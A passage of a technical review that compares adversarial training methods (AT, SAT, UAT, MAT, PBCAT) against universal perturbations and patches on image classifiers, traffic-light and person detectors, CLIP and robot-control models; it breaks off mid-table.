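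Developers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to adapt their attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) challenges part of that conclusion. Its program assembles attacks from reusable components and found 3.0% to 50.8% more successful perturbations than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. On the other 14, its results were similar or somewhat better.

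The starting point can also be adapted to the model. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) argues that random starts are inefficient because they do not depend on the model. By this standard, the evaluation by Metzen and colleagues is partly adaptive. They tuned the step size and momentum separately for every trained model, and their transfer attack reuses patches made for earlier versions of that model. However, they used the same kinds of noise and image starts for every defence. An attack designed specifically against MAT might begin by checking which classes and textures MAT's pool covers poorly.

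### Stronger attacks since 2025

Newer attacks can find universal perturbations that S-PGD misses. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports that its method changed more labels than every competing method on each of five ImageNet networks, with a lead of more than two percentage points on GoogLeNet. The method also beat S-PGD when the perturbations were transferred to other networks. Two other recent methods sometimes did worse than S-PGD in that test, so newer attacks aren't always stronger.

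Patch attacks now also target models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, as in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025). Patches made on an adversarially trained model tend to transfer better, but the paper describes adversarial training of such large models as prohibitive in practice. It imitates the effect of that training by adding faint image-specific perturbations while optimising the patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) combines patches with random image noise and tests them on ImageNet classifiers, but the defence it studies is a detector for patched images.

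These experiments address different questions from the comparison of AT, SAT, UAT and MAT, and cannot show how those models would perform against the new attacks. *IPG* comes closer to such a test, but for object detectors. After adversarial training, it attacks the detector again with newly computed patches and reports the results separately from those for the training patches. A similar test with the newer attacks would be most informative for MAT, because AT and UAT models already have less than 10% accuracy under the strongest patches.

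## How much robustness does each variant give against universal perturbations?

On CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training (AT) and universal adversarial training (UAT) both prevent nearly all the damage that a small universal perturbation does to an ordinary network. With larger perturbations and harder datasets, the methods differ more and their ranking changes. No experiment compares AT, UAT, SAT and MAT all at once. Different groups have used AT as a common baseline and compared it with UAT, with SAT, or with both UAT and MAT.

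### Small perturbations on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues trained wide residual networks at ε = 8 and attacked each with a universal perturbation of the same size. They computed the perturbation on training images and then added it to the validation images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% | 86.0 |
| AT with one FGSM step | 91.42% | 51.0% | 40.4 |
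| AT with seven PGD steps | 87.25% | 86.1% | 1.15 |
| UAT with the ADAM rule | 94.28% | 91.6% | 2.7 |
| UAT with the sign rule | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.7 |

Under attack, UAT with the sign rule is 5.7 points more accurate than seven-step AT. On clean images it is 6.25 points more accurate, so the attack lowers the UAT network's accuracy slightly more. UAT's advantage under attack therefore comes entirely from its higher clean accuracy, and the result doesn't show that UAT makes a network better at resisting universal perturbations. UAT is still more accurate in both cases and takes about a quarter of the computation to train.

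The FGSM row shows what happens when AT's inner loop is too weak: the universal attack cost that network 40 points.

Benz and colleagues repeated the comparison at ε = 8 with their own version of UAT. They also trained networks with seven-step AT. On CIFAR-100 these lost the least accuracy under attack, while on CIFAR-10 class-wise UAT lost the least:

| Data and network | AT, clean | AT, attacked | Points lost by AT | Points lost by UAT | Points lost by class-wise UAT |
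|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.8% | 82.6% | 1.2 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 86.8% | 86.1% | 0.7 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.2% | 54.7% | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 60.5% | 59.8% | 0.7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Benz and colleagues call AT the least robust of the three methods because it has the lowest accuracy under attack. But AT loses fewer accuracy points under attack than UAT in every row. The two rankings differ because AT lowers clean accuracy so much, by more than 20 points on CIFAR-100.

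Average accuracy also hides differences between classes. Under attack, the UAT network of Benz and colleagues had relatively low accuracy on birds, cats, deer and dogs. Class-wise UAT raised accuracy on these classes by a large margin.

A stronger attack might increase all of these losses. The attack used by Benz and colleagues left an ordinary wide network with 20.2% accuracy, while the attack used by Shafahi and colleagues left one with 9.2%, although the two networks weren't identical. Neither group tried the range of starting points that later exposed weaknesses in UAT.

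### UAT on ImageNet

At ε = 10 on ImageNet, a universal perturbation reduced an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy from 56.4% to 3.9%. UAT raised accuracy under attack to 42.0% but lowered clean accuracy to 49.5%. The 6.9-point drop in clean accuracy and the further 7.5-point drop under attack were both much larger than on CIFAR-10.

Shafahi and colleagues also trained a ResNet-101, a much deeper network. They report 7.23% accuracy under universal attack for an ordinary version and 74.43% for the UAT version. If 74.43% is also accuracy under attack, as the comparison implies, the attack had almost no effect, since an ordinary ResNet-152 has 76.8% clean accuracy. However, their wording leaves some doubt about which accuracy 74.43% is, and they report no separate clean accuracy for the UAT version, so the AlexNet figures are safer evidence.

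They did not train an AT network on ImageNet for comparison because they considered image-specific training impossible at this budget. The ten-class ImageNet test by Benz and colleagues has no AT network either, and its attack was mild enough that even ordinary networks kept about 49% accuracy.

### How large does the perturbation have to be?

In their main comparison, Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation makes the network misclassify at least 75% of images. A higher minimum budget means a more robust network.

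The search starts with the range from 0 to 255 and tries the middle value. If S-PGD finds a perturbation of that size that causes a 75% error rate, the search continues in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. After ten halvings, the remaining range is about a quarter of a unit wide. S-PGD may miss a smaller perturbation that would also work, so the result is an upper bound on the true threshold.

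The CIFAR-10 experiment started from an ordinary ResNet-20 with 93.25% clean accuracy and a threshold of 14.9. Copies of this network were fine-tuned with every combination of nine training budgets, four weights for the attacked images, and heaps of 1, 8 or 64 images, giving 108 networks. AT and SAT could then be compared by the best threshold each reached at the same clean accuracy.

SAT with heaps of 64 raised the threshold to 22.7 without reducing clean accuracy, and to 44.1 at about 90% accuracy. AT's threshold was about 5 lower at equal accuracy. SAT with heaps of eight performed about as well as AT.

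This advantage does not mean that sharing a perturbation makes training against it more protective. When both methods used the same settings, AT had the higher threshold and the lower clean accuracy in all 36 pairs of networks. The following networks all trained with a weight of 0.9 on attacked images:

| Training budget | AT, clean | AT, threshold | SAT (64), clean | SAT (64), threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
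| 2 | 91.45% | 32.9 | 93.18% | 22.2 |
| 8 | 82.97% | 50.6 | 91.42% | 32.9 |
| 14 | 76.35% | 58.3 | 89.32% | 43.3 |
| 26 | 68.20% | 59.8 | 83.10% | 54.0 |

SAT's training attack is weaker because each perturbation has to work on 64 images. It therefore harms clean accuracy less, and the developer can train with a larger ε. Sometimes this only makes SAT as robust as AT. For example, AT at ε = 2 and SAT at ε = 8 have almost the same clean accuracy and the same threshold. SAT does better among the networks closest to 90% clean accuracy, where its threshold is 44.1 and AT's is 38.1.

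Individual thresholds are noisy. With a weight of 0.5, increasing AT's training budget from 22 to 26 lowered its threshold from 93.3 to 63.8, although clean accuracy changed by only about two points. Mummadi and colleagues counted errors on just 512 test images. SAT's lead of about 5 is no larger than some of these fluctuations, but it recurs at many levels of clean accuracy, so it is unlikely to be pure chance.

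A network with a threshold of ε = 44 may still misclassify half the images at a much smaller budget. As a check, Mummadi and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed budget of 20 using the older universal attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. SAT with heaps of 64 again did better than AT.

On a 200-class subset of ImageNet at full resolution, SAT's lead over AT was smaller. The ordinary network, a Wide ResNet, had 77.6% clean accuracy and a threshold of 8.4. SAT with heaps of 32 raised the threshold to 15.0 with almost no loss of accuracy, or to 25.6 with a loss of about five points. Near 75% clean accuracy, the two methods were almost tied, with thresholds of 19.7 for SAT and 20.2 for AT. At a threshold of 28.9, clean accuracy was 70.0% with SAT and 66.7% with AT.

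These results help answer whether AT at a small budget protects against larger universal perturbations, which the inequality between the risks leaves open. The AT network trained at ε = 4 had a threshold of 23.9, almost three times that of the ordinary network. It therefore resisted universal perturbations far larger than its training budget, at least those that S-PGD could find.

Mummadi and colleagues also trained an AT network at ε = 10, a budget at which Shafahi and colleagues considered resistance to image-specific attacks on all 1,000 classes unachievable. The network had 63.5% clean accuracy and a threshold of 27.9. This shows that AT can be useful against universal perturbations even at budgets where its image-specific robustness may be poor.

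### The trade-off with image-specific robustness

Robustness to universal perturbations doesn't guarantee robustness to image-specific ones. The clearest comparison uses Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. Mummadi and colleagues tried to make the network output the labels of one particular street scene for every image. They counted the attack as successful if, on average, at least 95% of the pixels received those labels. They also ran an untargeted attack, which only had to make 95% of the labels wrong.

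To compare AT and SAT fairly, they chose one network of each kind with similar performance on clean images. Both scored about 45% on a standard measure of overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary network. The smallest successful perturbations were:

| Attack | Ordinary network | AT | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
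| Image-specific, targeted | About 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

SAT was nearly twice as robust as AT to universal attacks but only about half as robust to image-specific ones. Mummadi and colleagues attribute this to SAT's focus on added patterns, which leaves a network vulnerable to perturbations that erase existing ones. In their example of a street scene, the image-specific perturbation against the SAT network added vegetation from the target scene and weakened the edges of windowsills in the original. The universal perturbation instead added stronger patterns from the target scene.

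The AT network trained with a perturbation budget of 8 and the SAT network with a budget of 30, which may account for part of SAT's lead against universal attacks. But this difference can't explain why AT led against image-specific attacks. If only the size of the training perturbations mattered, SAT should have led there too.

The errors of the 200-class ImageNet networks also fit the explanation based on added patterns. Although the attack had no target class, the ordinary network assigned nearly all the attacked images to the same wrong class, as if the perturbation had added a strong feature of that class. The AT and SAT networks misclassified images into many different classes.

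The evidence for the explanation is limited. The Cityscapes experiment tested one network of each kind on 16 images, and nobody measured how much of an attack's success came from adding patterns and how much from erasing them. The successful universal perturbation is also large, at 111.7 out of a possible 255, and the target scene visibly dominates the image.

UAT shows the same trade-off on CIFAR-10. The UAT network was more accurate than the AT network under universal attack but much less accurate under image-specific PGD, where it scored 17.2%. Its accuracy was much higher when the attacker had no access to it, at 90.0% against image-specific perturbations computed on an ordinary network and 70.4% against those computed on the AT network.

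### Larger perturbations on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues tested AT, UAT and MAT at ε = 20 on Tiny ImageNet. They used the four kinds of attack from their patch evaluation, with the same search over step sizes and momentum values. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Clean | Noise start | Real-image start | Low-pass filter | Transfer attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
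| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| AT | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| UAT | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| MAT | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

AT's worst case is lower than any of its four other attack results, presumably because the most damaging attack varied between runs. When that happens, taking the minimum in each run before averaging gives a lower figure than averaging each attack first.

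In the worst case, MAT kept about 80% of its clean accuracy, compared with 44% for AT and 37% for UAT. MAT did best in every column, so its lead did not depend on one kind of attack. Its accuracy also varied little with the attack settings, whereas AT and UAT withstood some settings well and failed under others. Early in training, MAT was less robust than the other methods, but it later overtook them.

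All three methods, including MAT, lowered clean accuracy by seven to nine points. MAT and AT had the same clean accuracy.

SAT is missing because Metzen and colleagues found no stable training settings for it. They expected a well-configured version to do slightly better than AT, based on earlier results from Mummadi and colleagues. That is reasonable, but those results came from other datasets and did not include MAT. If "slightly better" means a few points above 0.21, MAT would still be clearly ahead.

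The experiment also does not show which part of MAT produced the gain. Compared with AT, MAT adds learned starting points, different target classes and a choice of the worst of five starting points for each image. Metzen and colleagues removed these parts one at a time only in their patch experiments. Because they designed MAT, an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

### Why did UAT lose its lead over AT?

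Under universal attack, UAT was 5.7 points more accurate than AT on CIFAR-10 but four points less accurate on Tiny ImageNet. Most of this reversal came from clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, UAT lowered it by less than two points and AT by eight, while on Tiny ImageNet, UAT lowered it by nine and AT by seven. On both datasets, the attack reduced UAT's accuracy more than AT's.

The larger number of classes probably isn't enough to explain the reversal. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and Tiny ImageNet has 200, yet Benz and colleagues found that UAT led AT by 12 points under attack on CIFAR-100. However, they still used a budget of 8, and nobody has repeated their comparison at 20.

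The larger budget is a more likely cause. It allows many more strong universal perturbations, and a network that trains on one at a time may remain vulnerable to many of them. UAT also noticeably reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 10. But a larger budget should also make AT harder, because the attack on each individual image becomes much stronger. On CIFAR-10, the AT networks of Mummadi and colleagues lost 20 points or more of clean accuracy at training budgets of 18 and above.

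AT's small loss of clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet may therefore be a sign that its training attack was weak. Metzen and colleagues gave the attack five steps, with a budget of 0.078, and drew the step size for each image log-uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.02. Half of the draws are below about 0.0014, and five such steps move an entry by at most 9% of the budget. Only about one draw in 20 is large enough for five steps to cover the whole budget. In the original version of AT, seven steps could cover nearly the whole allowed range.

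This version of AT trained largely on perturbations close to random noise, and still beat UAT. A stronger inner loop might have made it more robust to universal perturbations, but would probably have reduced clean accuracy further.

Metzen and colleagues also used a smaller step size than the original UAT. After each batch, they moved every entry by about one-eighth of the budget instead of the full budget. Because they changed the step size, the budget and the dataset together, the results don't show how much each change contributed.

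The stronger test attacks explain less than one might expect. UAT's main problem with patches, overfitting to attacks that start from noise, hardly appears here, since its accuracy was 0.23 whether attacks started from noise or from real images. AT was ahead under each of the four attacks, not only in the worst case. However, each column reports the most damaging combination of step size and momentum for that kind of attack, so a single untuned attack like those in the CIFAR-10 experiments might have produced a different order.

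The budget and the two sets of training steps are therefore the most likely causes, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Separating them would require training UAT with its original step size on Tiny ImageNet at ε = 20, and AT with steps large enough to use the whole budget. Running the Tiny ImageNet attacks on CIFAR-10 networks would show whether UAT keeps its original lead. These comparisons include no published CIFAR-10 result for MAT, so its advantage at small budgets is also unknown.

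### Comparisons since 2022

Later work supports the view that image-specific adversarial training gives substantial protection against universal perturbations, but most of the tests are easier than those of Metzen and colleagues. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on ResNet-50s with various defences. Adversarial training resisted them better than the alternatives, which included transforming the input and training on images with altered styles. The most effective version of adversarial training limited the largest change to any pixel. These results are probably optimistic, because the attacker never optimised a perturbation against the defended networks.

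Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiments show how much the details of adversarial training matter. They fine-tuned ordinary networks on at most 5% of the training data and averaged the results over six networks. The targeted PGD in the table used the same target class as the test attack, which a real defender would not know. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

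| Fine-tuning | Accuracy under universal attack | Images given the attacker's class | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted PGD | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| Targeted PGD | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 2.2% | −11.0 points |

Democratic Training, the method proposed by Sun and colleagues, had 69.3% accuracy under attack, which was higher than both PGD versions of adversarial training but lower than TRADES. Their conclusion that it defends better than adversarial training with equivalent settings therefore holds only for the PGD versions. However, Democratic Training lost about two points of clean accuracy, much less than TRADES.

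Ordinary PGD fine-tuning did surprisingly badly, losing more clean accuracy than TRADES while giving far less protection. Fine-tuning briefly on a small part of the data may have damaged the networks without making them robust, so these results are weak evidence about AT with a full training run. As with Democratic Training, the universal perturbations seem to have been computed on the networks before the repair, and computing new ones on the repaired networks might narrow the differences.

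Newer attacks are also stronger than those used in the older comparisons. Sun and colleagues found that S-PGD reduced the average accuracy of six ordinary networks to 27.3%, while a newer method, SGA, reduced it to 11.9%. SGA is meant to avoid the poor local maxima where universal attacks can get stuck. In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, perturbations computed with S-PGD on a vision transformer changed 40.5% of labels when transferred to five convolutional networks. Perturbations from the paper's own method changed 54.6%, and the method also had the best average result against every defence tested.

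Some of Mummadi and colleagues' thresholds would probably have been lower if they had used these attacks. Metzen and colleagues reduced the risk of poor local maxima by trying many settings and starting points, but they also relied on S-PGD. It is hard to predict whether newer attacks would change the ranking of the methods, because an attack that is stronger against ordinary networks may not be stronger by the same amount against hardened ones.

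No comparable measurement exists yet for vision-language models. Research on these models often uses CLIP, which classifies an image by matching it with written descriptions of the possible classes. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), which studies transferable attacks against CLIP, cites several universal attacks on vision-language models, including one that uses a single perturbation to deceive models across both images and texts.

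Most defences for CLIP have followed AT. According to *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), fine-tuning the image encoder on attacked images makes it more robust with much less computation than adversarial training from scratch. The paper's method builds its attacks from richer class descriptions so that they still work if the wording changes slightly. Each perturbation therefore has to work across several texts, rather than across several images as in SAT. It is an open question whether training on these perturbations also protects CLIP against a single perturbation added to every image, and how SAT, UAT or MAT would perform on such a model.

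## How much robustness does each variant give against universal patches?

Only one published experiment appears to have tested AT, SAT, UAT and MAT together against universal patches. Under the strongest patch, MAT kept 53% accuracy and the other methods kept at most 9%. Errors in the test attack would have to be very large to explain that gap. The settings used to train AT, SAT and UAT are a more serious source of doubt.

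### Four methods on Tiny ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues trained the same small residual network from scratch with each method, five times over, for 75 passes through the data. All four methods trained on patches that covered about 14% of the image, at random locations. After training, the attacks computed new patches against each finished network, with the same search over starting points, step sizes and momentum values as in the perturbation experiment. The table gives average accuracy:

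| Training | Clean | Worst case | Noise start | Real-image start | Low-pass filter | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AT | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| SAT | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| UAT | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| MAT | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

UAT's large lead over AT under attacks that start from noise is misleading, because it almost disappears when the attacks start from real images. MAT's accuracy is nearly the same for both starting points, and it stayed at or above 0.5 under every attack setting in the search.

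SAT's 0.33 under the transfer attack is similarly misleading. The search over step sizes and momentum values did not cover the transfer attack, and a well-tuned attack starting from noise left the same networks with 0.07. SAT would have ranked second under the transfer attack alone.

MAT scored six points lower under the worst patch than on clean images. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable, since any patch of this size, even a plain grey one, hides a seventh of the image.

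MAT also had the highest clean accuracy, four points above ordinary training, although it had lowered clean accuracy by seven points when it trained on universal perturbations. Metzen and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation, in which training on patches keeps the network from fitting the training images too closely. Results from two simpler treatments support this explanation. Networks trained without any attack, on images with a block of random noise or a piece of another image pasted in (CutMix), reached an accuracy of 0.57 on clean images. Neither treatment helped against universal patches, which reduced accuracy to 0.02 for both. In the patch experiments, UAT was the only method that reduced clean accuracy.

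### Which parts of MAT matter?

For patches, unlike perturbations, Metzen and colleagues removed MAT's components one at a time:

| Version of MAT | Noise start | Real-image start | Low-pass filter | Transfer attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Pool begins as noise | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| No target classes | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
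| One random patch instead of the worst of five | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| One attack step instead of five | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Stored patch fully replaced after each attack | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Clean accuracy was 0.58 in all the reduced versions. Starting the pool as noise lowered robustness by 30 points, and no other change lowered it by more than eight.

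When the attack started from noise, the version with the noise pool was as accurate as the full version, so that test alone would not have shown the difference between them. The low-pass attack reduced the noise-pool version's accuracy the most. Fine grain from the original noise probably survives in many of its training patches because most of the step sizes are small, and smooth patches may be rare in its training.

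In three of the reduced versions, the transfer attack found weaknesses that the other attacks missed. With a single attack step, for example, networks kept at least 0.53 under every new attack but only 0.46 when the attack began from patches made earlier in training. These networks may have lost some of their resistance to old patterns, or S-PGD may no longer have found those patterns from a new start. Full MAT had 0.55 under the transfer attack and showed no sign of either problem.

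These figures also limit how much of MAT's advantage over UAT can be due to meta-learning. With one attack step, REPTILE's update loses the term that distinguishes it from joint training, yet MAT's worst-case accuracy was still 0.45, five times UAT's. Most of the advantage must therefore come from other parts of the method, such as using a thousand patches, initializing them from real images, or choosing the worst of five. Nobody has tested UAT with real-image initialization, which would be the simplest way to measure the effect of that change.

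Under the transfer attack, a larger pool made the networks more robust, but choosing the worst of ten patches instead of five brought no further gain.

When MAT draws one random patch instead of comparing five, it needs only as much computation as AT, and its robustness was still 0.48, compared with 0.06 for AT. The version with one attack step needs less computation than AT, with seven forward and two backward passes for each weight update, compared with six of each for AT.

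### Did the other methods get a fair trial?

The baselines use MAT's code with different settings, and Metzen and colleagues did little to tune the baselines' step sizes. This hurt AT most, because its steps were so small that most of its training patches stayed close to random noise.

The results look as one would expect from such an attack. Networks trained on plain noise blocks, with no attack, scored 0.57 on clean images, 0.04 under attacks from noise, 0.06 under attacks from real images and 0.10 with the low-pass filter. AT scored the same or one or two points higher on these tests. In this experiment, AT did little more than paste noise onto the training images, so the 0.06 doesn't measure what AT can do against universal patches.

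SAT took much larger steps than AT and also failed. This weakens the idea that AT only needed larger steps, but doesn't refute it, because SAT had to fit each patch to a whole batch and AT only to a single image. The experiment didn't include an AT network trained with steps as large as SAT's, which would settle the question.

There is a second gap. MAT differs from AT both in where its patches begin and in whether it keeps them, and the experiment covers only some of the combinations:

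| What happens to the training patch | Begins as noise | Begins as a real image |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted unchanged | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attacked for five steps, then discarded | 0.06 | Not tested |
| Attacked for five steps, then partly kept | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The figures are worst-case accuracies. The bottom row differs from the middle one in keeping the patches, using target classes and choosing the worst of five. Learned starting points would account for most of the gain if a network trained on real-image patches with five attack steps and no pool stayed near 0.06, and for much less if it reached, say, 0.40. The left column shows that keeping the patches helps when they begin as noise, though the extra components may account for part of that gain.

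UAT also used much smaller steps than in its original version. Larger steps might have produced more varied patches, or patches that changed too erratically to become strong.

The other suspicion is that MAT did well only because its pool and the real-image attack start from the same kind of patch. Its 0.53 and 0.55 under the low-pass and transfer attacks speak against this. So does a test with the gradient-free search Patch-RS, whose starting blocks of plain colour resemble neither noise nor photographs:

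| Training | S-PGD from noise | S-PGD from real images | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.229 |
| SAT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.255 |
| UAT | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.267 |
| MAT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.569 |

MAT is also by far the most robust here. Patch-RS was less effective against it than S-PGD was, so this test shows no sign of gradient masking. Against UAT, Patch-RS was stronger than one of the two gradient attacks and weaker than the other, which suggests that UAT's apparent robustness came from the attack's starting point.

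On this evidence, MAT is robust to universal patches on Tiny ImageNet, at least to those that anyone has searched for. The size of its lead over a well-tuned AT is much less certain. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison, so the only evidence is five runs of one small network by the group that designed MAT.

### Traffic lights

Metzen and colleagues also hardened a traffic-light detector based on YOLOv3. A detector draws a box around each object it finds, and a patch can make it miss real traffic lights or detect false ones. Recall, the share of real lights that the detector finds, reflects only the missed lights. Mean average precision also falls when there are false detections.

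The patches measured 64 × 64 pixels on images of 1,280 × 704, less than 0.5% of the area, and during training they never covered a traffic light. Mean average precision on clean images was 0.41 for every version in the table:

| Training | Noise start | Low-pass filter | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| UAT | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| MAT, pool begins as noise | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
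| MAT, pool begins as real images | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| MAT, noise pool, one attack step | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| MAT, noise pool, one step and one patch | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

All the hardened detectors look about equally good against attacks that start from noise, though the best version of MAT is marginally the worst. Larger differences appear only with other attacks. UAT, for instance, fell to 0.29 when the attack started from pieces of real images and to 0.26 with the low-pass filter.

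The ranking matches the one on Tiny ImageNet, but UAT kept nearly two-thirds of its clean score here, compared with less than a fifth of its clean accuracy there. The patch here is far smaller relative to the image and lies beside the objects, and there are only four classes, so a patch probably has fewer ways to cause errors.

The last row is hard to interpret. That version resembles UAT, with one patch and one step, yet it scored nine points lower. In a pool of ten, some patches will get a useful step size, but a single patch depends on one random draw. This version also moves its stored patch only a quarter of the way after each attack. The low score may therefore be due more to the patch changing slowly than to the attack having only one step.

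Real lights were difficult to hide. The strongest patch for hiding them reduced the ordinary detector's recall to 0.37. UAT kept a recall of 0.45 under every kind of attack, and the MAT detectors' recall was slightly lower. By this measure UAT is as good as MAT, and Metzen and colleagues consider missed lights potentially the more dangerous error on the road.

The attacks that still worked against the hardened detectors mostly caused false detections on or near the patch. The patches that caused these detections often looked somewhat like traffic lights, though not enough to fool a person. As a detector becomes more robust, an attacker may have to make the patch look more and more like the real object, and at some point a detection there is no longer an error of the usual kind.

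Neither AT nor SAT took part in this test. (Training used one image at a time, so SAT, which shares a patch within a batch, would have been the same as AT.)

### Person detectors

Recent work on detectors mostly concerns patches that people could wear or carry to avoid detection. These cover part of the person, unlike the traffic-light patches.

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested the old approach of training on stored patches, using the detector YOLOv10. Over five rounds, they computed universal patches against the current detector, then retrained it on images in which a quarter of the people carried one. Each patch took about three and a half hours to compute. In separate experiments, they made either one or three new patches per round and trained on either the latest patches alone or all patches so far.

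Training on one new patch per round, without keeping older ones, achieved little. Averaged over all rounds of detectors and patches, a patch lowered average precision by 0.10 from the detector's 0.52 with plain grey patches. With three patches per round, detectors did better against the kind of patch they had just trained on, but each was worse than its predecessor against patches from the round before. Such forgetting is a concern in UAT too. Keeping all the earlier patches prevented this forgetting, but new patches still worked and accuracy recovered only partly.

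The experiment by Bayer and colleagues suggests that adversarial training on a few stored patches is not enough to harden a detector, which fits the older findings on stored perturbations. They draw the broader conclusion that adversarial training alone is not enough, but their experiment provides little evidence about methods that attack the model in every batch. Even the detector trained on the most patches saw only 15 in five rounds of training, while MAT on Tiny ImageNet used a thousand, all of which changed as the network changed. Training did not harm clean performance, which stayed at 0.58 or 0.59.

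Their test patches all started from random noise and used the same optimisation settings. Given what happened to UAT, some of the robustness they found could disappear under attacks with other starting points. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) aims in part to widen the choice of test patches. It collects universal patches from several attack methods and detectors, because different methods produce visibly different patches. This collection makes tests easier to compare, but a defended detector still needs to be tested with attacks computed against it.

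A more successful method attacks the detector in every batch. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combine two image-specific attacks during training: a patch on some of the objects and a faint perturbation over the whole image. The method divides each patch into small squares and keeps the half to which the detector's loss is most sensitive. For one of their tests, the attacker optimises a single patch over a set of photographs of people, with full access to the defended detector, so this is a universal attack. The table gives average precision in per cent, under a more lenient criterion than that of Bayer and colleagues:

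| Detector | Ordinary training | AT with faint perturbations only | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |

PBCAT was the most robust of the three on every detector, and on Faster R-CNN it lowered the score on clean images by less than one point. Its gain over ordinary training varies greatly between detectors and is only four points on FCOS. Its lead over AT on FCOS, which Li and colleagues stress, is 28 points, mostly because AT left that detector more vulnerable than ordinary training did. AT with faint perturbations can evidently help or hurt robustness against universal patches, depending on the detector.

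Training Faster R-CNN on the patches alone gave 35.4%, slightly worse than ordinary training. Adding the faint perturbation raised this to 72.8%, and selecting the most sensitive squares raised it to 77.6%. These results are limited evidence against training on patches because, as with AT on Tiny ImageNet, the training patches may have been too weak to improve robustness much. They could change each pixel by at most 64 units out of 255, while the test patch could take any colour.

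Making the patches larger helped only up to a point. With a coarser division into squares, the detector scored 78.3% when the patch's side was 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, 80.4% at 42% and 63.4% at 57%. Li and colleagues suspect that very large patches destroy too much of the object for the detector to learn from the image.

They did not test MAT because, they said, it was made for classification and adapting it would take a lot of computation, which would grow with the number of objects in the image. The computation grows this way only if each object needs its own separately chosen and attacked patch. The traffic-light experiment shows that MAT can train a detector with one patch per image. We therefore still don't know whether MAT or PBCAT protects better against a patch worn on the body, though finding out would take fairly little computation.

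### Robot control

A robot that follows written instructions using a camera sees many images during one task, so *When Robots Obey the Patch* defines the attacker's goal as a single patch that works in every frame, at varying positions and across different scenes. Defences for vision-language-action models, which control such robots, concentrate on the visual encoder, the part that turns the camera image into numbers for the rest of the model.

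Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, harden the encoder with a method similar to UAT. The algorithm carries one patch from batch to batch and updates it with several attack steps in each. It restarts the patch from noise at fixed intervals so that the encoder does not fit one particular patch. The attack needs no labels because it seeks the patch that most changes the encoder's output and that output's match with the written instruction. Training then moves the encoder's output for patched images toward the original encoder's output for clean ones.

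Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested this defence independently on simulated robot-arm tasks, with a patch in the view of each of the robot's two cameras. "Old patches" in the table are those computed against the undefended model, and "new patches" those computed against the model under test. Each figure is the percentage of 500 attempts that succeeded:

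| Tasks | No defence, no patch | No defence, old patches | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches |
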